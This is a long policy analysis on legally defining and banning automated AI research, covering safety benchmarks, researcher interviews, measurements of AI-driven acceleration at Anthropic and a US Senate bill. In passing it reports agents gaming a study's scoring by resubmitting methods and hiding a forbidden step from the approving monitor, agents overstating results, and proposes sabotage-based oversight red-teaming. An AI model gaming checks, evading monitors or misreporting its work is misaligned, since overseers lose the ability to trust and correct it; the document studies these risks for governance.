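Ren, Basart and colleagues blamed safetywashing on companies' public relations, researchers' need for grants, and a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. A ban would add a much stronger motive, because the label would determine whether the work was legal. Their method can't classify every project. TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capabilities, but a training technique might raise a model's score without making the model more capable. They also left out interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

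Later studies found that safety benchmarks often conflict with each other too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models very differently. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability than to scores on other benchmarks for the same property, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. Refusal benchmarks did measure something distinct. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

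In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for agents. One benchmark asks a model to read records of what agents did and decide which were unsafe. Models' scores correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 when safe and unsafe records counted equally, but at 0.16 when only the safe records counted. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

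A law shouldn't define safety research as work that raises scores on safety benchmarks, because a company could often meet that definition by training a bigger model. Requiring the benchmark scores to have a low correlation with capability would be better, but regulators would need results from many models to measure the correlation, and a project's legal status might change as new models came out.

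### What AI researchers think of red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers whether a clear line was possible. They invited 182 and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had in the past. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

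Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it.

The researchers agreed much less about what to do. Field and colleagues asked them to suggest red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. They also had an optional question about a treaty prohibiting AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves, and sometimes mentioned the Beijing rule. The researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

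They mainly doubted that a concrete line would correspond to the danger. People fear "autonomous self-improvement", but nobody has a good way to measure it. Test scores are easy to measure, but a model could reach a given score without starting a runaway process, or start one at a lower score. A researcher at a frontier company thought AI might automate AI research and it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case the line would have blocked useful progress. Another said that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". A former frontier-company researcher was more positive, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

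Almost all of them favored more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and five clearly preferred this to fixed thresholds. The sample is small and may be skewed, since only 14% of those invited took part and ten of the 25 were recruited through contacts and recommendations. The objections to red lines don't depend on how representative the sample is, and the problems with safety benchmarks support the main objection.

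### Five ways to draw the line

Lawmakers could sort projects by intent, topic or expected effect. They could also let the research go ahead but limit who sees the results, or have a review body decide case by case. Suppose they had to deal with four projects:

- an interpretability study that works out what the parts of a model do
- a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon
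- a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, that makes training cheaper
- a group of AI agents looking for ways to make models more honest

| Line drawn by | Interpretability | Weapons test | Optimizer | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the stated purpose | Allowed |
| Topic | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends whether the list names their goal or their use |
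| Expected effect | Usually allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Disputed |
| Who may see the results | Allowed, but outsiders may lose access | Allowed, with secret questions | Allowed inside the company | Allowed, with limits on sharing |
| Review body | Probably approved | Approved with conditions | Probably refused | Approved as a program, if at all |

The most natural way to define safety research is by its intent. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses the idea that research belongs to the field if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI, and suggests that many safety researchers would agree. The 2017 work on human feedback clearly qualifies under this definition. But the optimizer might qualify too, if its inventor says that cheaper training will let universities run more safety experiments.

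Intent works better as a criterion when it is combined with something measurable. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests giving an international project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and are aimed at certain dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research or chip design. Trusted companies that accept oversight might get permission for other large runs. Regulators would have to judge the purpose of a few large runs instead of thousands of small experiments, but the optimizer's inventor could continue their work.

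A list of topics is easier for researchers to follow. The categories in MIRI's draft treaty combine topics with effects. *Article VIII*, a broader version on the website If Anyone Builds It, restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". That clearly covers the optimizer, and it might unexpectedly cover interpretability research too. A team that found that a model barely used a third of its layers would learn something about how the model works, but also how to make a more efficient one.

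*Expected effect* is closest to what people care about, but it requires a forecast, and people still dispute such forecasts for human feedback. Even a successful safety technique can have bad effects, because a method that makes a model obey its developer might also make it obey a criminal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of this risk. Tests can backfire too, since a developer can train a model to do well on them. One expert quoted in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research on predicting AI's future abilities would help people advance them, which could offset the safety benefits.

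Limiting *who sees the results* suits the weapons test best, because a developer can announce that a model failed while keeping the questions secret. It would do little in the case of the optimizer, because the company that invented the optimizer could use it immediately, and secrecy would protect that company's lead.

A *review body* can look at details that no general rule covers, as the gain-of-function panels do in biology. Mark and Scher think a system of government approval is sound policy, and expect the main legal obstacle in the United States to be the limits on how agencies make rules. A panel that takes weeks over each decision also could not review training methods one by one, because agents can try about 150 of them within two days. It could instead approve a whole research program, including the score the agents optimize, the models they train and the systems they can access.

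The most workable approach is probably to use a list of topics for clear cases and a review body for doubtful ones. The agents would be the hardest case for both, because people disagree about whether their work makes AI safer at all.

### An exemption for automated safety research

A ban on automated AI research would also stop automated safety research, unless it made an exception. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence of what safety research might be lost. In the study, groups of five agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten common failings of AI models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program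 then scored the trained model. This loop is nearly the same as the one Karpathy's agent ran, except that the score measures safety.

For all ten failings, the agents' top method improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failings. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so agents could be worth using even if they were considerably worse than people.

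In another experiment, the team used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model's scores on the same ten failings. A ban on AI building AI would almost certainly cover this experiment, even though its purpose was safety. An exemption for such work would also have to include a check for capability gains, which the team didn't need. Its scoring program rejected methods that made a model significantly less capable, but not methods that made it more capable.

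The main reply is that nobody can yet trust agents with this work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers can directly measure whether a model has become more capable, but they can't safely release a powerful model just to find out whether it will do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge whether, taken together, it shows that the model is safe. People are bad at checking such judgments, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

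The agents may also repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose five safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if copies of one AI model designed all five tests and gave them the same blind spot, the chance could be close to 20%. A developer who wrongly assumed independent errors would be far too confident in the tests.

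Better benchmark scores don't answer this objection. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas ordinary AI research shows what a system can do. On that view, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a 99.9% score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the program that approved their code.

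The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failings that existing tests can measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automation is most dangerous where people can't reliably check the results. An exemption could therefore let agents search for training methods that score well on tests people had chosen, while people still decide whether a model is safe. The exemption would still give companies a reason to present capabilities research as safety research, so inspectors would need to see both the score and the code.

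How much the exemption matters depends on how long a ban lasts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it. By the same logic, a ban on automated capabilities research would give them more time with each generation, but only if they could still use the models. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause of frontier research so that the industry can make development safer. If safety researchers couldn't use agents during a short pause, they could get much less of that work done. This would matter less under the MIRI draft, which allows for a halt of decades.

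An exemption would also need independent checks on the agents. In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each agent's code and also served as the monitor that approved it.

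## 2026: Measurements of how far AI does AI research

A law against automated AI research would probably have to allow some automation, because programmers at AI companies already use AI tools all day. Legislators would then need a measurable limit on how much automation is allowed. In 2026, Anthropic and several outside groups published figures that might be used to set one, but the figures seem to contradict each other.

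### Anthropic's figures and Epoch AI's scale

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, and that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

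In August, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates". Both terms come from a scale that Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) had proposed in June:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups or polishing, without changing how people work |
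| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of a task that a person drives and reviews |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions |
| 4, leads | Does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

If a company leaves an agent to tune its training code overnight and an engineer picks the best changes in the morning, the work probably rates a 4. If the company adopts the changes without anyone reviewing them, the work rates a 5. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that a 4 requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it.

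Epoch AI built the scale to go with a list of more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. The list is modeled on O\*NET, which describes about 1,000 American jobs, but too vaguely to track AI research. For example, its first task for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". A percentage based on them also depends on how many tasks the work is divided into. If AI led 16 of 60 equally weighted tasks, its share would be 27%. Splitting ten of the other tasks in two would lower the share to 23%, even though the work itself had not changed.

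### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so Thomas Kwa of METR, an independent evaluator, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for researchers' overall output. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every economic model he considered. His conclusion assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and that the code is no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree.

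His reasoning is based on bottlenecks. If each research idea takes a day of coding and a day of other work, and neither can replace the other, then even instant coding would let a researcher finish only twice as many ideas, and so write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase can't happen under those conditions, so either researchers have found useful ways to put more code into each idea, or much of the extra code adds little. A reader of Kwa's note described something like the second case, in which people test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

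Asking people how much faster they work has a similar problem. In a May survey, METR (2026) distinguished speed (how long tasks take) from value (what a person's team or managers would find useful). Respondents reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, someone may use AI to make ten charts in an hour when only one was worth making. The same month, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, saying the cited results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

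Experiments can avoid some of these problems, but they are getting harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. For a later experiment, METR (2026) cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers had become faster by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

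METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that is more convincing than a survey because it assigns AI models at random, though METR has only piloted it. Each participant got one of two Claude models and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. But the experiment compares two models rather than comparing work with and without AI, and it covers only one task, which has an obvious measure of success.

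### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect on a whole company came in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

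The data included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computation used for each, and test scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR did not ask to try those models and was not given the chance, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

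The interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper.

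METR considered other evidence too, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The unreleased models mattered to this conclusion. The newer internal models make it much less plausible that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue this. METR dated each internal model from when most employees could use it, because it could then start helping to build the next one. A regulator who measured progress by product launches would be working with old information.

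METR said that because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. A legal test based on such evidence would be awkward, because an accused company would want the evidence kept secret and the public would want to see it.

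### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A law against automated research also has to separate AI's contribution from other causes of a company's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try many ideas they would once have skipped, because each used to take a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

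In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff also estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this estimate is compatible with a doubling of progress, although the two seem to conflict. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

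Her argument has three steps. First, models improve through more training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2. Second, better methods come from researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labor. If compute plays a smaller role in the first step, less labor is needed, and Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9 times. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labor, perhaps ten times the original amount.

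Tadepalli disputes the second step. He argues that a company whose researchers had many more ideas to test would want to give them more computing power too. In the formula he uses, if labor and computing power grow in proportion, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of that labor comes from hiring, so he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This is compatible with METR's finding, which is about computing power for training rather than for experiments. But his argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't see how much computing power it actually added for experiments.

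This disagreement would matter in court. If AI agents generate so many good ideas that a company buys more chips to test them, its lawyers could attribute the resulting progress to the chips. A regulator could reply that the company would not have bought the chips without the agents. Tadepalli's conclusion supports restricting research computing power directly, which would avoid having to decide what caused the progress.

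### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy already contains a threshold of this kind. To meet it under the version that took effect in July 2026, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI doing AI research, not to other inputs such as compute. The company meets the first condition if it observes or expects such a pace.

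Anthropic's handling of the threshold shows how difficult it is to apply. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

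In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

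The words "or expect" let the threshold apply before the danger arrives, which is an advantage over rules that require proof. But they also make the threshold depend heavily on the company's own forecast. Anthropic decided that its forecast met the threshold at a time when omitting a risk from a securities filing could have exposed it to lawsuits. A company that faced a ban for reaching the same conclusion would have a strong reason to forecast a figure just below the threshold, such as 1.9. A statute would need an outside body to make the forecast, or at least to see the data behind it.

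### Agents working without people

METR studied people working with AI. Two other groups tested whether agents could do research alone, and the agents did much worse.

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving agents a problem that researchers had already solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen that work and could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results.

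This comparison is demanding because the human method was good enough to be worth copying, and most human ideas would also fall short of it. The comparison also uses only one method. Epoch AI will have trouble reusing the test because newer models may learn about the method in training. Two models that already knew of it did better but still did not match it.

In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers.

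The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. According to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own AI reviews caught many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

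Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. It recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on their early decisions. If the agents only got stuck, a better scaffold might help a lot. A reader of the essay similarly said that budgeting time and deciding when to change direction may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model.

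A later test suggests that high benchmark scores aren't enough to establish how far AI does AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR's estimate for Anthropic is based on.

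### How fast engineering and weak research can both be true

These results are compatible because people at Anthropic still chose most of the questions and decided what the results meant, while AI did much of the work in between. In the solo tests, AI worked without people. *When AI Builds AI*, the report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, roughly distinguishes the tasks of research scientists from those of research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses and interpret unexpected results, while engineers write the code for experiments and fix bugs. Toner and colleagues found that AI was most useful for engineering. One participant from an AI company was using it to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

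A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much progress this allows. If engineering takes a share *p* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If engineering takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.98 times faster. Progress could therefore nearly double even if AI contributed nothing to scientific judgment. If engineering took 90% of the time, the same improvement would make the project about nine times faster.

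Many quick experiments can partly replace judgment, so the two kinds of work are not as separate as the formula assumes. Karpathy's agent kept fewer than 3% of the changes it tried, which would be a very poor rate for a person spending a day on each. Trying many changes works when a computer can score each one quickly and good answers are close to what already exists. Epoch AI's test also had a clear score, but the agents fell far short, so a clear score doesn't seem to be enough when the best answer requires a substantially new idea.

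Future progress depends on whether the remaining human work becomes a lasting bottleneck. Participants in the CSET workshop mostly fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress toward very advanced AI and the other expecting a slower rise that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, the first group can treat METR's doubling as the start of a self-reinforcing process, and Cotra argues that simply extrapolating it would imply superintelligence within a year. The second group can reply that AI has sped up the easy half of the job and that this half can't get much faster.

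METR's assessment gives the first group somewhat more support. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't evaluate this finding because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Kirgis and colleagues think that progress on easily checked tasks won't by itself lead to broad recursive self-improvement, but they plan to repeat their tests regularly to see whether agents' judgment improves.

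### Which measures could serve as a legal test

A legal test needs a measure that someone outside the company can check and that the company can't easily lower without changing what it does:

| Measure | Result in 2026 | What outsiders would need | How a company could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | More than 80% | Records of who wrote each change | Credit employees for code they lightly edit |
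| Share of work AI leads | 26% | Logs, and a fixed list of tasks | Split tasks or rate them lower |
| Staff's estimate of their speed | About 12 times | Interviews or a survey | Encourage modest answers |
| Pace of progress | About 2 times | Scores for unreleased models | Leave its best model out of the tests |
| Research by agents alone | 15% and 2% of a human gain; two papers rejected | Access to the model and unpublished research | Supply a weaker version of the model |

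The share of code that AI writes would be a poor threshold because companies passed any plausible limit before legislators could set one. The share of work that AI leads is more informative, and independent auditors could rate a random sample of projects themselves. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which figures like this would trigger limits. Nobody has shown that the danger begins somewhere between 26% and 50%.

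The pace of progress is a much closer measure of what people fear, but the uncertainty is as large as the effect. Suppose a law forbade a company to progress more than twice as fast as it used to. With METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a regulator who had to prove a violation would lose, because the true figure could easily be below 2. If the company had to prove compliance instead, it would lose on the same evidence. Legislators would therefore decide the outcome when they assigned the burden of proof. They would also have to decide which years count as the old pace, and whether to count other signs of acceleration, such as how quickly models are getting better at predicting text.

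Tests of agents working alone have the opposite problem, because agents can clearly fail them even while AI doubles the pace of progress. The tests could still warn of the last step, from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them. Regulators would need a steady supply of unpublished research to test with. They would also have to keep changing the tests, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

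Chan and colleagues (2026) propose tracking several indicators, including AI's performance on research tests, improvements in how efficiently developers use compute, and the views of staff. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* objects that these indicators lag behind events and don't show how much automation is too much. That makes them better suited to mandatory reporting than to a prohibition. Such reporting is worth requiring because, as the CSET report points out, the public otherwise depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

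Two other proposals by Chan and colleagues measure oversight instead of speed. In one, a company examines past defects in its work to see how serious they were, how long they took to find, and how much review the faulty work had received. In the other, called oversight red-teaming, the company directs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and sees whether its normal checks catch the attempt.

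The sabotage test could be the most useful of these measures to a regulator. It has a definite result, an outside auditor could run it without warning, and a company that wanted a better score would mostly have to improve its checks. The test would need many attempts, because catching 45 out of 50 acts of sabotage would be consistent with a true rate between about 78% and 97%. It would also provide little information about damage that nobody thought to simulate. But a law could require a minimum score before a company lets agents lead its research, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove how fast the company would have gone without them.

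## 2026: Bills in the US Congress against AI that builds AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) would forbid any AI system that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, although no reliable measure of automated research exists yet. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

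They announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, the sponsors cited the OpenAI agents' attack that July. They also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards, and said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

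### A ban, a pause and a list of traits

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's two definitions: a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' earlier outline, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, covered systems that merely match people. The change probably matters little in practice, because an AI that matched people at most tasks could presumably do AI research, and a separate part of the bill would forbid that ability.

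Work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (roughly the EU's threshold), would stop at once. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take a while, judging by the delays in gain-of-function policy. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

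The rule most relevant to automated research bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it lists six. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The others include a system's ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

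The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The missing definition matters less because the first trait describes the process without requiring that a system improve *itself*. That trait could therefore cover Karpathy's agent, which worked on another model. The trait about modifying functions is closer to a traditional ban on self-modification and would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote its own scaffold. Read literally, it would also cover a spam filter that learns from its users, unless a listed trait counts only when it "could lead to" superintelligence in the system at hand.

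How much the definition covers also depends on whether courts treat the six traits as a complete list or as examples. If they are examples, the test becomes "could lead to", and almost any advance in reasoning or memory might meet it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similarly open definition, but it exempts chemicals held for permitted purposes, while the first trait has no exemption based on purpose.

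Congress has defined banned products by their features before. Its 1994 assault weapons ban named some guns by make and model and covered others by listing features. A semiautomatic rifle with a detachable magazine, for example, was illegal if it had two of the listed features, such as a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling very similar rifles. AI developers would find it much harder to remove a model's ability to do research, because that ability depends on the same programming and mathematical skills that customers pay for. They could train the model to refuse such work, but it would still have the ability, and users might find ways around the refusals.

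### Possession, recklessness and prison

The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the traits. It explicitly covers deployment inside a company, so a developer couldn't keep an automated researcher for its own staff and sell only weaker models. This is an improvement on rules that apply only from public release.

"Possess" has much wider consequences. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the Mendel Gödel Machine showed how much a scaffold can add to a fairly small one. If the banned "system" is the whole agent, a student with such a model on a laptop would violate the ban only after adding the scaffold. If the model alone counts because of what it could do inside a scaffold, the student already possesses a banned system. "Fund" raises a similar question about investors, and perhaps about customers who pay for a subscription.

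Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. It could therefore be enough for prosecutors to prove that a manager knew the next model might well be an automated researcher, even if the manager didn't want to build one. Anthropic would find such knowledge hard to deny after telling investors that it expected future models to help double its pace of progress.

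This standard could also discourage testing. Suppose two startups each train a coding model that turns out to be able to do AI research. The one that tested for this ability, found signs of it and carried on would have a weaker defense than the one that never tested. A law could avoid this by requiring the tests.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forcing a company to dissolve. The nuclear comparison makes more sense for a laboratory deliberately building a superintelligence than for a student with a laptop.

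### The first trait applied to five cases

Five kinds of work, from routine to nearly autonomous, show what the first trait might cover. Suppose for now that a company uses a separate tool for each.

A code completion tool suggests the rest of a line that a programmer has started typing. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and the tool halves that, the project takes 85% as long, so it goes about 1.18 times as fast. Few people would say that the tool greatly accelerates research. But it automates some typing, so it is legal only if automating "the process" means automating more than a small step.

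*Automatic tuning of training settings.* A search program tries five values for each of three settings, such as how strongly each error changes the weights, and keeps the best of the 125 combinations. It automates a whole task researchers used to do by hand, so it is harder to exempt than code completion. The company's best defense is that choosing settings is only one part of the process of AI research. It could also argue that a fixed search procedure isn't AI, or that it could never lead to superintelligence.

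*AI-written training data.* DeepSeek kept about 600,000 solutions written by an intermediate model to train R1. At ten minutes each, people would have needed 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, to write them, so the model greatly accelerated that step. Whether this is covered depends on whether preparing data counts as "research and development". It isn't necessarily research, but it is easily part of developing a model. If it counts, almost any model that is good at mathematics is at risk of being covered, because it can write such data, even if nobody uses it that way.

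An agent running experiments overnight thinks of a change, runs the experiment, reads the score and decides what to try next. This is the clearest case for applying the word "automate", even if the resulting improvement is small, because "greatly" applies only to acceleration. The company would mainly argue that people still chose the goal and decided in the morning which changes to adopt. A court that required the *entire* process to be automated would have to accept this argument, but that would permit much of what the sponsors seem to be worried about.

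Suppose the company moves the same agent to safety research by giving it a new score, such as how often a model tells the truth. The agent is still covered, because safety research on AI is AI research and the agent still has the capacity to do other AI research. Only an explicit exemption could exclude it.

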